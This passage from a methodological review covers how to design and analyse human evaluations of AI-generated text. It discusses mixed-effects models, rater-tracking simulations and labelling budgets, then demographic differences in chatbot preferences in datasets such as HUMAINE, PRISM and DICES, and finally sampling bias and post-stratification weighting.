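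A compromise is to divide the participants into groups, each with its own set of texts. Three groups of eight people with ten texts per group would give a standard error of 0.15. Steen and Markert used this kind of design for their own ratings, with 20 sets of five documents and three people per set. Some overlap is useful because a team can check whether readers agree about a text only if more than one person has read it.

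Even with separate texts, each person can contribute only a limited amount of information. If two judgments by the same person have a correlation of ρ, then k judgments are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In the example, ρ is 0.25/1.5, or one sixth, so ten judgments are worth four and an unlimited number would be worth six. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applied this formula to a language model that rated the same answers repeatedly. The correlation was so high that ten ratings of an answer were worth between one and two independent ones. That result concerns a model, and human judgments of different texts may be much less correlated, but the limit works in the same way.

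Extra judgments per person help most when people are inconsistent from one judgment to the next but similar on average. *Power Contours* (Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues, 2020) measured both kinds of variation in existing psychological data. In a gambling task with 504 participants, individual choices varied about three times as much as people's averages did (standard deviations of 0.47 and 0.15). Increasing the number of choices per person from 5 to 40 cut the number of people needed from 400 to 200, but going from 40 to 100 made little further difference. If each person rated separate texts and the variances matched those in the summary example, using ten texts per person instead of one would cut the number of people needed to a quarter. Using a hundred would reduce it by only another 30%.

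### Mixed-effects models

The standard way to analyse such data is a *mixed-effects model*, which estimates the average difference between the systems together with the variation among people and among texts. For the summary ratings, the model is

difference = average difference + person's leaning + text's leaning + residual

The average difference is a fixed effect, a single number that the study estimates. The leanings are random effects, which means that the model treats the 24 people and 10 texts as samples from larger groups and estimates how much the leanings vary. It then calculates the standard error of the average difference from these variances, much as the formula above does. It also works when people read different or partly overlapping sets of texts.

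If the team analyses the original ratings instead of the differences, the model needs two random effects for each person. A *random intercept* allows some people to be harsher than others, and a *random slope* allows them to differ in how much they prefer one system. Leaving out the slope is a serious mistake, because harshness already cancels when everyone rates both systems, and a model with only intercepts still treats people's preferences as independent noise. Steen and Markert included both effects for annotators and for documents. Their model also treats the ratings as ordered categories, so the step from 1 to 2 need not be as large as the step from 4 to 5.

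Judd and colleagues also warn against telling the software that each participant had separate items when everyone had the same ones, an error they have seen in published work. The model then leaves out the variation among items, and false positives increase.

With very few participants, the model can't reliably estimate the variance between people. Three people provide only three leanings, however many texts they read. With three people, a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation of people's leanings would run from about half the estimate to more than six times the estimate. With 24 people, it would run from about 0.8 to 1.4 times the estimate.

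The estimate can also come out as exactly zero. With three people, ten texts and the variances used above, this would happen about a quarter of the time. The fitted model would then include no differences between the three people's preferences, and the standard error would be far too small. Software often gives a warning when this happens, but removing the person effect to stop the warning leaves the standard error too small.

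A complicated model may fail to produce a stable answer. Judd and colleagues generally recommend including every source of variation that the design allows and, if the model is unstable, dropping complex interactions that are unlikely to exist. They also use the Satterthwaite approximation, which widens the interval when a variance is estimated from few people or texts. This adjustment, which gives the multiplier of 4.3 for three people, reflects the uncertainty but can't reduce it.

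A team can check in advance whether its planned analysis will work by running it on simulated data. The tutorial *Simulate data with crossed random factors* creates artificial data with known variation among people and items, fits the model, and compares the estimates with the true values. Card and colleagues used similar simulations to calculate statistical power.

### What happens when simulations keep track of raters

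*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) tests how much repeated raters matter in real collections of human labels. It uses three datasets that record who gave each label. In DICES 350, 123 raters each labelled the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety. In the Toxicity dataset, 17,280 raters labelled 107,620 social media comments in batches of 20. In D3code, 4,309 raters from 21 countries labelled 4,554 texts for offensiveness.

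The simulations compared two artificial models against human labels. Model A was as good as possible because its answers were labels from another random draw of the human raters. Model B was the same except that the researchers replaced a share of its answers at random, 30% in the main results. A good test should find that A is better, so the question was how many human labels it needed to do so. The researchers drew the labels in three ways:

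- Items and raters: draw a set of texts and a set of people, and use each person's labels on all the drawn texts. This keeps a person's habits intact across texts.
- Raters within items: draw a set of texts, then draw new people for each one. This treats every label as if it came from a separate person.
- Batches: draw batches of texts, then texts within each batch, then people who worked on that batch. This keeps a person's habits intact within a batch.

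In the Toxicity data, 500 labels were enough on seven of eight performance measures when each text had its own draw of people. With batches, four of those seven measures required 2,500 labels and the other three required 1,000. Because the researchers tried only certain budgets (250, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and so on), the measured fivefold increase from 500 to 2,500 could reflect a true increase between twofold and tenfold.

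The effect in DICES was less consistent. With 5,000 labels, tracking raters across conversations raised the p-value for accuracy from 0.019 to 0.045, but for seven of the eight measures it did not change the smallest number of labels needed for significance. The eighth, precision, needed 50,000 labels without tracking and never reached significance with it. Tracking made more difference when model B was harder to tell from A, with only 20% of its answers replaced. The F1 score, a common measure, then needed 50,000 labels instead of 5,000, and accuracy, which needed 25,000 without tracking, did not reach significance even with the largest number tested.

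Tracking raters also changed the best mix of people and texts. For one measure of error in DICES, 1,000 labels were enough with or without tracking, but the best number of raters per conversation rose from 40 to 100. With tracking, every rater labels every conversation, so this means 100 people and 10 conversations. The study measured how well models match human labels, so these numbers don't apply directly to studies of which system people prefer. But it shows that treating labels from the same person as independent can make a dataset look much more informative than it is.

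### Dividing a fixed budget

A team that can afford 1,000 judgments could collect one on each of 1,000 texts or 20 on each of 50. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice with real labels and simulated data. For every dataset, at least one performance measure could distinguish two models with no more than 1,000 labels, and the smallest budget that was enough almost always had more than ten raters per text. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), by two of the same researchers, concluded that the usual one to five raters per text is often too few.

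Other work supports collecting more texts rather than more ratings of each text. Steen and Markert found that, at a fixed cost, one judgment per summary gave more power for comparing systems than several did. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) describes a 2026 result by Dorner and Hardt that also supports labelling new items over relabelling old ones, provided the budget is large enough and certain assumptions about comparisons between two options hold.

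The advice differs mainly because the studies have different aims. To estimate the average difference between two systems, a team doesn't need to know the exact opinion on each text, since the noise averages out across texts. More texts reduce both the text term and the residual term in the standard error, while a second opinion on the same text reduces only the residual term. But measuring how closely a model matches the range of human opinion on each text requires more than one or two raters per text. Korn and Welty recommend more texts for checking a model against the majority vote and more raters per text for capturing the spread of opinion.

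In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found a similar split in simulations based on real ratings. When they counted how many texts each model won, adding texts helped more than adding raters per text. When they measured the size of each model's error against the average human rating, adding raters per text helped more, sometimes up to 100. With 1,000 texts, this second measure needed at least 25 raters per text to reach significance, or 25,000 ratings in total. The required total depends heavily on how similar the simulated models are, so it doesn't contradict the 1,000-label figure in *Forest vs Tree*.

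Both of these simulations assumed that ratings of different texts were independent, as they would be if each rater judged only one. The number of raters per text is separate from the number of people in the study, since 1,000 texts with one judgment each could be rated by 1,000 people or by two. In the summary example, 300 judgments from 30 people would give a standard error of 0.12 with three judgments on each of 100 texts, and 0.11 with one judgment on each of 300. If three people made all 300 judgments, the standard error would be about 0.30 either way. The number of people recruited matters much more than whether a study collects more texts or more ratings per text.

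Choosing texts carefully offers only limited help. Lee proved that when preferences are spread fairly evenly across types of prompt, no way of dividing the votes among the types does much better than dividing them proportionally. A curated set of questions can help by reducing the variation between prompts, which was 1.5 times smaller in MT-Bench than in Chatbot Arena. But Judd and colleagues point out that a more uniform set of items also narrows the range of items to which the result applies.

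### These participants or people in general

For the same data, the standard error depends on what the team wants to know. If it only wants to know what its own participants would prefer on other texts, it can treat the participants as fixed and leave out person variance. If it wants to know what other people would think of the same texts, it can leave out text variance. In most papers, the aim is to generalise to both other people and other texts. The table gives the standard errors for the variances used above, where "other people" means people recruited in the same way.

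| Conclusion | 24 people, 10 texts | 24 people, 100 texts | 240 people, 10 texts | 3 people, 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| These participants, other texts | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Other people, these texts | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Other people, other texts | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.29 |

A common analysis averages each participant's ten differences and runs a paired t-test on the 24 averages. This answers the question in the middle row and correctly accounts for variation between participants, but its standard error of 0.12 is too small for a claim about news summaries in general.

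With the same variances, a study with 3 annotators and 170 texts, the typical size in the audit by Mei and colleagues, would have a standard error of 0.06 for its own annotators' preferences and 0.29 for the preferences of people in general. Using many texts is enough to support a conclusion about the annotators themselves. Sometimes that is all a team needs, for example when the annotators are the three editors who will use the system.

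Many texts can also make up for having few people when nearly all qualified people would give the same answer. For example, if three trained annotators check whether summaries contain invented facts, person variance may be close to zero. With 1,000 texts, the standard error would then be about 0.02, even for a conclusion about other trained annotators. But three people are too few to show how much annotators in general differ, so the team needs outside evidence that person variance is this small, such as earlier studies with more annotators.

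## Do age, gender and background change how people judge AI text?

Groups differ only slightly, on average, in how they judge AI text. Age and country show the clearest differences, while men and women usually give similar ratings. Expertise can matter more than any of these when a text can be right or wrong. People within each group disagree far more than the group averages differ, so age or nationality poorly predicts what a particular person will prefer.

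Measuring differences between demographic groups takes hundreds or thousands of people, and much of the evidence comes from four large datasets. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a ranking of chatbots based on votes from people in the US and the UK. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains scores that people around the world gave to chatbots' replies. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains safety labels, and *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) contains offensiveness ratings. D3code's ratings are of social media comments, so its results apply to AI text only indirectly.

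| Dataset | What people judged | Participants | Main traits recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAINE | Two of 28 chatbots, side by side | 23,404 in the US and UK | Age, ethnicity, politics |
| PRISM | Replies from 21 chatbots to their own questions | 1,500, born in 75 countries | Country, age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education |
| DICES | Safety of chatbot conversations in which a user tried to provoke a bad answer | 104 in the US for 350 conversations; 160 in the US and India for another 990 | Age, gender, ethnicity, country |
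| D3code | Offensiveness of social media comments | 4,309 in 21 countries | Country, age, gender, moral values |

### Age

HUMAINE has the strongest evidence on age. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous chatbots for at least three turns. The participant then picked a winner or declared a tie, both overall and on four narrower qualities, such as communication style. Petrova and colleagues recruited separately from 22 groups, or strata, defined by age, ethnicity or political affiliation within each country. One person could take part in several groups.

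Their analysis gives each chatbot an overall skill, θ, and adjusts it for each age, ethnic and political group. For a given participant, the advantage of chatbot i over chatbot j is

η = (θᵢ − θⱼ) + (uᵢ − uⱼ)/√3

where u is the sum of a chatbot's adjustments for that participant's three groups. The chances that the participant prefers i, declares a tie or prefers j are in the ratio exp(η) : ν : exp(−η), where ν reflects how common ties are. Estimating all the adjustments together helps to separate, say, the effect of being over 55 from the effect of being a Republican.

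Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 chatbots. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked 1st among Americans aged 18 to 34 but 5th among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked 2nd in the younger group and 10th in the older one. Gemini did better with older people and came first among them in both countries.

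Older participants also declared more ties, 12.5% against 9.7% in the youngest group. Ties on task performance and reasoning rose with age from 32% to 39%, while ties on communication style stayed between 17% and 20%. Older people apparently found it harder to tell which chatbot was more competent, but no harder to tell which had the better style.

Some of the movement in rank is noise. Many of the lower-ranked chatbots had scores too close to separate, so a tiny change in the estimates can move one past several others, and ranks would shift somewhat even between groups formed at random. But noise also affects the comparisons between ethnic and political groups, where ranks moved only about half as far. The finding that age mattered most is therefore more reliable than the figure of 2.8 places.

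Groups may also rank models differently because they ask about different things, rather than because they judge answers differently. In PRISM, older people talked more about travel and elections than younger people did, and the type of conversation changed how the models ranked. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial subjects but not when people could ask about anything, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. HUMAINE's participants chose their own topics, so differences in topic could explain part of the gap between its age groups.

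All three HUMAINE authors work for Prolific, which recruits research participants and supplied the ones for this study. The conclusion that evaluations need demographically balanced samples suits Prolific's business, so an independent replication would be valuable. The data are public, which at least makes it easy for others to repeat the analysis.

The effect of age is less clear for other kinds of judgment. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) introduced POPQUORN, a dataset that includes 262 people's ratings of how offensive Reddit comments were. On a five-point scale, people aged 25 to 39 gave ratings 0.14 to 0.19 points lower than the youngest participants. However, the analysis treated the ratings from each person, about 50 in all, as independent. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalysed the ratings with a random intercept for each person and found no clear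 effect of age, gender or ethnicity on its own.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports a strong age effect in DICES but gives its direction inconsistently. According to the main text, each older generation gave about 35% fewer "safe" ratings, but according to the caption of the age chart, "unsafe" ratings fall with age. The paper is therefore better evidence that the generations differed than that any particular one was stricter.

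### Gender

Most studies find little average difference between men and women. In POPQUORN, women's offensiveness ratings were 0.02 points lower than men's, a difference that chance could easily produce even before allowing for repeated ratings. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) examined how people labeled tweets as sexist or not, where one might expect gender to matter. Women were slightly more likely to call a tweet sexist, but the difference was not significant.

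Homan and colleagues estimated an 89% probability that men and women differ in how they judge the safety of chatbot conversations, but only a 38% probability that the difference is large. The gap varied with ethnicity. South Asian women were more likely than white raters of either gender to rate a conversation as unsafe, while East Asian women were less than half as likely as white men to do so. The dataset had only 24 East Asian raters, men and women together, so the estimate for East Asian women could easily change with a few more people.

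HUMAINE can't show whether gender affects preferences between chatbots, because its analysis included only age, ethnicity and politics. Petrova and colleagues list gender among the traits future work should add.

Gender and age can also affect whose judgments remain in a dataset. Participants in D3code could answer that they didn't understand a comment. Women gave this answer for 5% of comments and men for 3%, and people aged 50 and over gave it slightly more often than younger people. Davani and colleagues removed these answers before comparing offensiveness ratings, so they lost slightly more data from women and older people.

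### Ethnicity and country

Ethnicity can strongly affect how people judge a text that touches on a group's history. In one DICES conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters. Women and men differed much less, at 61% and 55%. Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, so the gap is probably much larger than usual. Across all the conversations, they found no clear differences between most ethnic groups when they held other traits constant.

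In the original POPQUORN analysis, Black participants' offensiveness ratings averaged 0.29 points higher than white participants', and Hispanic participants' averaged 0.30 points lower. These differences, among others, were no longer clear once Maurer and colleagues accounted for each participant's rating habits.

The evidence for differences between countries is stronger. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023), average offensiveness scores were above 1.2 among participants from Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina, but below 0.6 among those from China. Differences between world regions remained after the analysis accounted for age, gender or socio-economic status.

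Even so, region explained little of the variation between individual ratings. The test for regional differences that adjusted for gender gave an F statistic of about 32, with 7 and 7,515 degrees of freedom. This implies that region explained about 3% of the remaining variation (7 × 32 / (7 × 32 + 7,515)). The test that adjusted for age implies slightly less.

These differences between groups may be smaller for everyday AI text. Davani and colleagues chose half of the comments in D3code because they were likely to cause disagreement, and another 40% because they mention a religion, gender or sexual orientation. Readers from different countries have more reason to disagree about these comments than about a summary of a football match.

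PRISM shows how much chatbot rankings can vary with where participants live. Out of 21 models, Llama 7B dropped seven places among participants in Asia, Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa, and PaLM 2 dropped four in the US. All three models date from 2023. Kirk and colleagues also found that the top ten models were hard to separate with only 100 participants drawn at random from the whole sample. Each region had only a fraction of the 1,500 participants, so some of the regional movement is probably noise.

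### Expertise, education and language

When a text makes factual claims, the reader's knowledge may matter more than any demographic trait. Someone without medical training can tell whether a chatbot's health advice is clear and kind, but may not notice that it gives the wrong dose. Clinicians can catch the error, but may be worse at judging whether a patient would understand the advice.

In DICES, safety experts labelled the same 350 conversations as the other raters. Aroyo and colleagues found that the experts' label differed from the other raters' majority vote in 34% of conversations. In 30% the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and in 4% it was the other way round. Using the majority vote instead of the experts' label would therefore have lowered the share of conversations labelled unsafe by 26 percentage points. The experts write the guidelines for such ratings, so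 they may have applied a stricter standard rather than noticed more problems.

Studies have repeatedly found that people with a background in AI or computing respond differently from others to explanations of AI decisions, as Peters and Carman (2023) point out in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*. People with this background may already know how to read the scores and highlighted images that these explanations often contain. Computer science students are therefore a poor substitute for the public in these studies, even if their ages and genders match the public's.

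There is less evidence about formal education. Homan and colleagues' analysis of DICES included 50 raters with a high school education or less and 196 with at least some college. Ratings differed noticeably by education mainly among Indigenous raters, but there were only ten of them, so the difference is worth following up but not yet established.

The effect of first language is also uncertain, partly because participants in these datasets already knew English. PRISM included only English speakers, and D3code's participants had to report a high level of English. Aroyo and colleagues cite earlier work in which raters' first language, age and education affected how well hate-speech detectors performed, but that doesn't show how a second-language reader would rate a chatbot's prose.

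In D3code, participants in North America, Oceania and Western Europe said they didn't understand about 6% of the comments, compared with 2% to 4% in the other regions. This is surprising, because many people in those other regions were presumably reading in a second language. They may have been less willing to admit that they didn't understand a comment. If so, some of their offensiveness ratings reflect misunderstandings that the dataset doesn't record.

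### Experience with AI

People's experience with AI has changed faster than their other traits. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited PRISM participants back after two years, and 530 took part. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of them who used language models daily rose from 5% to 32%, and the share who had never used one fell from 19% to 2%. A sample with the same mix of experience as ordinary users in 2023 would now contain far too many beginners.

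The change in experience didn't greatly alter what people said they wanted. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own 2023 descriptions of how AI should behave, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. But people may tend to agree with something they once wrote, and nearly half made at least small edits when given the chance.

People's stated preferences are also a limited guide to how they judge a text. In the original PRISM study, the qualities participants called important beforehand were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing a reply. The stable descriptions of what people want therefore do not show whether experienced users judge actual answers differently.

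Experience with AI text probably matters more for spotting it than for choosing the more pleasant of two replies. Someone who reads chatbot prose every day has had many chances to learn its common phrases and structures, whatever their age or gender.

If HUMAINE's younger participants used chatbots more, some of the difference between age groups could come from experience rather than age. The analysis had no term for AI use, so it can't separate the two.

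### How little a trait reveals about one person

Inferring a person's view from the average of their group is called the ecological fallacy. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) tested whether people's demographic information helps a model predict their individual labels. Maurer and colleagues list it among the studies that found no convincing evidence of a benefit, but they also cite several that did find one.

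D3code found low agreement even among people from the same region. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Davani and colleagues measured 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and 0.09 to 0.11 between each region and the others. Two North Americans agreed slightly more with each other than with people elsewhere, but still too little for one to be a good substitute for the other.

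In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, by contrast, differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in labels, leaving 8% for demographic traits and everything else. The share depends heavily on the choice of texts. Texts will explain most of the variation when they include both blatant sexism and harmless small talk, whereas D3code concentrated on comments that divide people.

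A trait can have a significant effect even when it explains little overall. In the tweet study, ethnicity and region were both significant. The odds of annotators from Africa calling a tweet sexist were 0.06 times those of the reference group. A ratio that extreme may reflect a few unusual annotators rather than a difference across the continent.

Maurer and colleagues carried out the broadest reanalysis, covering more than 205,000 judgments by over 8,000 people in four datasets of harmful comments. Their models allowed for differences between individual people and texts, and included personal traits, features of the wording, and combinations of these. To avoid false discoveries, they used a method that pulled weak or uncertain effects towards zero. They counted an effect only if its 90% credible interval excluded zero. Under the model, this interval has a 90% probability of containing the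 true value.

No demographic trait passed this test on its own in POPQUORN or in a separate hate-speech dataset. For D3code, Maurer and colleagues randomly split the participants into halves and analysed each separately. The only personal characteristic with its own effect in both halves was how strongly people valued protecting others from harm. In the fourth dataset, the most consistent predictors were whether people were happy to see a particular comment and whether they thought a site should remove it. These answers are so close to the toxicity rating that they explain little about why people differ.

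Raters' traits did matter in combination. In the hate-speech dataset, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger ones, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger ones. Opposite patterns like these can cancel out on average and make age look irrelevant. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised older people's offensiveness ratings more than younger people's.

These combinations need replication because the models searched through as many as 5,264 possible effects. Only about half of the effects in D3code appeared in both groups when the participants were split in two. In the hate-speech data, Hindu annotators seemed to react differently to slang and misspellings, but this was due to which texts they happened to receive. The method is also conservative, so it can miss small real effects of a trait.

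DICES gives only a rough upper limit on how much demographic traits explain. In Homan and colleagues' analysis, ethnicity, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection together explained 28% of the variation in safety ratings. The phase had the largest effect, and the last phase used different conversations, so the traits alone must explain less than 28%.

PRISM-X tested whether people rate a chatbot more highly when it has a description of their demographic traits. Kirk and colleagues gave some chatbots only this description and others a fuller profile that also summarised the person's past preferences. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the two kinds together 3.6 points lower on average than a generic model. The chatbots with only the demographic description averaged 52, and those with the fuller profile averaged 59. Both kinds gave shorter answers, which accounts for much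 of the gap with the generic model, but the result is no evidence that a demographic description is enough to predict what someone will like.

Training on ratings from the whole PRISM sample worked better. It raised scores by 4.3 points over the generic model, and tailoring the training to each person's own ratings added only another 1.5.

### How small differences can change a ranking

A trait can explain almost nothing about individuals and still change which system wins. In the example of news summaries, suppose that younger people favour system A by 0.1 points on average and older people favour B by the same amount. Within each age group, individual preferences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. If the groups are equally large, age explains

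0.1² / (0.1² + 1.2²) = 0.7%

of the variation. About 53% of younger people would prefer A, compared with 47% of older people. Guessing someone's preference from their age would be right only 53% of the time, yet A would rank first among younger people and B among older people.

A small difference in ratings changes ranks more when many systems have similar scores. If their averages are 0.05 points apart, a system that one group rates 0.2 points lower falls about four places. HUMAINE's average shift of 2.8 places could therefore come from very small differences in how much each age group likes a chatbot. A system with a lead of 0.8 points would stay ahead in both groups.

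Some of the variation between individuals also comes from people judging inconsistently, which no trait could explain. In PRISM-X, participants talked to four chatbots, then rated and ranked them. They ranked their highest-rated chatbot first only 69% of the time. Demographic traits therefore explain a larger share of the variation in people's stable preferences than in their recorded judgments, though that share may still be small.

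In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues simulated what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew groups of people from the US sample, found the model each group rated highest, and measured how much others liked it. Groups of 100 men tended to pick a model that the full US sample liked less than the one picked by 100 people of any gender. Groups of 100 white people tended to pick a model that the full sample liked slightly more than the one picked by mixed groups, but that people who weren't white liked less. Even the most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when they saw it alongside three others.

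## How far can a skewed sample move the result, and can weighting repair it?

The effect of demographic skew depends on how far the sample's mix differs from the population's and on how differently the groups judge the text. For two groups, the bias is the product of these differences:

bias = (group's share of the sample − its share of the population) × (its average − the other group's average)

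In the study of news summaries, suppose that people under 35 make up 30% of the target population but 75% of the participants. Suppose also that 70% of under-35s prefer system B, compared with 50% of everyone else. B's share in the population is

0.30 × 70% + 0.70 × 50% = 56%

but the study will, on average, find

0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 50% = 65%

The bias of 9 points is the excess share of younger people (45 points) times the gap between the groups (20 points). With more than two groups, the bias is the sum, over all groups, of each group's excess share times its average.

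The rule also helps when a paper reports its participants' ages but not how each age group voted. If 65% of this sample prefers B but the population is evenly split, the skew alone could explain the difference only by adding 15 points. That would take a 33-point gap between younger and older people in their preference for B (15 / 0.45). Age differences in large datasets are mostly modest, so a gap that wide is unlikely. The skew may well have exaggerated B's lead but probably didn't create it, although with only 24 participants, chance could have.

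### Why a larger sample doesn't help

The table shows what happens if the team keeps recruiting the same way. The last column gives the size of a random sample with the same typical error, counting both noise and bias.

| Participants | Standard error | Bias | How often the 95% Wilson interval contains the true 56% | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 10 points | 9 points | 89% | 14 |
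| 100 | 5 points | 9 points | 54% | 24 |
| 2,400 | 1 point | 9 points | almost never | 30 |

With 24 people, the random error is about as large as the bias, and the interval is wide enough to include the true figure most of the time. With 2,400 people, the interval narrows to about 63% to 67% and excludes the true figure. Even an unlimited number of participants recruited the same way would give an estimate only about as accurate as one from 30 people drawn at random.

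Researchers can rarely measure this kind of bias because they don't know the true figure. COVID-19 vaccination in the US was an exception because there were official counts. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with those counts. One recruited about 250,000 people a week through Facebook, and by mid-May 2021 its estimate was 17 percentage points too high. The estimate from a Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per round was 14 points too high. The third survey, by Axios and Ipsos, had only about 1,000 responses per round, but its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. Ipsos drew the participants from a panel it had recruited by postal address, and it supplied tablets and internet access to panel members who had none at home.

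Bradley and colleagues calculated that the Facebook survey estimated the national vaccination rate in April 2021 only as accurately as a random sample of fewer than 10 people would have. The same arithmetic applies to studies of which summaries people prefer, although the subject is very different.

### Imbalance from chance alone

Even a random sample of 24 people is often unbalanced. If the population is half men and half women, at least 16 of the 24 will be the same gender about 15% of the time. An even split is only slightly more common, at 16%. In a sample of 12, at least eight will be the same gender 39% of the time, and a panel of three will be all men or all women 25% of the time.

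Chance imbalance in a random sample does little harm, and the standard error already allows for it. In a random sample of 24 from the population above, the share of under-35s would typically miss 30% by about 9 points either way. With a 20-point gap between the age groups, that moves B's result by about 2 points. Fixing the share of under-35s at exactly 30% would lower the standard error only from 10.1 points to 10.0, because nearly all the noise comes from disagreement within each age group.

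But chance doesn't explain every imbalance. Fewer than one in 100,000 random samples from this population would include 18 or more under-35s. The excess almost certainly comes from how the team recruited, so its next study will probably have the same skew.

### How recruitment skews a sample

The most familiar source of skew is recruiting university students. Among CHI studies from 2014 that reported whether their participants were students, Caine found that 28% used only students, or 19% after excluding studies with extreme sample sizes. Recruiting colleagues has a similar effect, and colleagues at a technology company also know more about AI than most people do.

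Researchers also tend to recruit in their own countries. Linxen, Sturm and colleagues (2021) found in *How WEIRD is CHI?* that 81% of CHI papers had participants from a country where at least one author worked. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) No participants came from 102 of the world's 195 countries. However, samples were becoming more varied, and the non-Western share rose from 16% in 2016 to 30% in 2020.

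These figures cover only the 39% of papers that stated the participants' country or gave enough information to infer it. Linxen and colleagues observed that papers rarely mention the country when readers can assume it is the US, so the true Western share is probably higher than the 73% they reported. Among the quarter of papers with detailed information on education, about 70% of participants were university students or graduates.

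Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023), in *WEIRD FAccTs*, applied the same method to FAccT, the main conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in AI. Of 128 papers from 2018 to 2022, 84% had only Western participants and 63% had only Americans. They also recalculated the CHI figures paper by paper and found that 76% of those papers had only Western participants. The comparison is weak evidence about recruitment, because 70% of the FAccT papers reused existing datasets, such as one on American incomes, instead of collecting new data from people. The papers that did collect new data were slightly less Western.

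Men have long outnumbered women in studies of how people use computers. Offenwanger and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnosing bias in the gender representation of HCI research participants*, interviewed 13 researchers and compiled data on participants' gender from 1,147 CHI papers. They found that women were underrepresented, that non-binary participants almost never appeared in the data, and that some research topics were more prone to imbalance than others. *15 Years of (Who)man Robot Interaction*, a review of all 684 full papers from the main conference on human-robot interaction between 2006 and 2021, also found that men were overrepresented.

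Recruiting online doesn't always solve the problem. Offenwanger and colleagues found that the representation of women was getting worse in studies on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Samples from Prolific can be better balanced by gender and still lean young and educated. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of the hidden instructions companies give chatbots, had 109 Prolific participants, of whom about 46% were under 35 and only 12% were 55 or over. The researchers accepted only fluent English speakers who had used conversational AI and had completed at least five earlier Prolific studies. The first two requirements make sense for a study of chatbot users, but the third favours people who regularly take part in research.

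Voters on public leaderboards are self-selected. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) expects its users to be mainly "LLM hobbyists and researchers" and warns that this could bias the results. The French government runs a similar site for comparing chatbots in French, and *compar:IA* (2026) reports that the site's users also lean towards people already interested in AI or digital tools. It adds that visitors may write short test questions instead of doing real tasks, so the prompts may be unrepresentative too.

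LMArena, the site that grew out of Chatbot Arena, says in its *FAQ* for voters that more votes make the leaderboard more "reliable and representative". More votes do make it more reliable, in that the scores contain less noise, but they make it more representative only if the new voters come from underrepresented groups.

### Weighting the 24 participants

If a team knows how its sample differs from the population, it can count some participants more than others. This is called weighting, or post-stratification. Each person's weight is

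weight = group's share of the population / its share of the sample

In the example, 18 of the 24 participants are under 35 and 6 are older. The weights are 0.30/0.75 = 0.4 for each younger person and 0.70/0.25 = 2.8 for each older one. The 18 younger people then count as 7.2 and the 6 older people as 16.8, which restores the population's mix of 30% and 70%. With these weights, the expected result is the correct 56%.

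The cost is more noise, because most of the result now depends on six people. Each older participant counts seven times as much as a younger one, and a single older person who switches from A to B raises B's share by almost 12 points. The usual measure of this cost is Kish's *effective sample size*:

(sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights = 24² / (18 × 0.4² + 6 × 2.8²) = 11.5

The weighted study is therefore about as precise as one with 11 or 12 equally weighted people. This figure doesn't account for any remaining bias, unlike the equivalent random sample sizes in the table above.

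With so few people, weighting can add more error than it removes. In this example, it raises the standard error from about 10 points to 15. The unweighted estimate has a typical error of 13 points from noise and bias together, so weighting makes the estimate slightly less accurate. If the proportions stay the same, weighting starts to improve the estimate at about 36 participants, and with 2,400 it cuts the typical error from 9 points to 1.5. With a smaller gap between the age groups, a study would need more people before weighting helped.

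Large studies can lose precision to weighting and still be precise enough. Petrova and colleagues had more than 23,000 participants when they weighted their chatbot ranking to match US and British census data. In the Census Bureau's vaccination survey, uneven weights multiplied the variance by 4.4 to 4.8, but the survey was still as precise as a simple random sample of more than 15,000 people.

Weighting also works on labels for training AI models. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) simulated a population in which half the people were more likely than the other half to call a tweet offensive. They started with six annotators of each type per tweet, then removed three of the more sensitive ones. They gave the six less sensitive annotators a weight of 0.75 and the three remaining sensitive ones a weight of 1.5. Since only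 the ratio matters, they could use each label from the first group once and each label from the second group twice.

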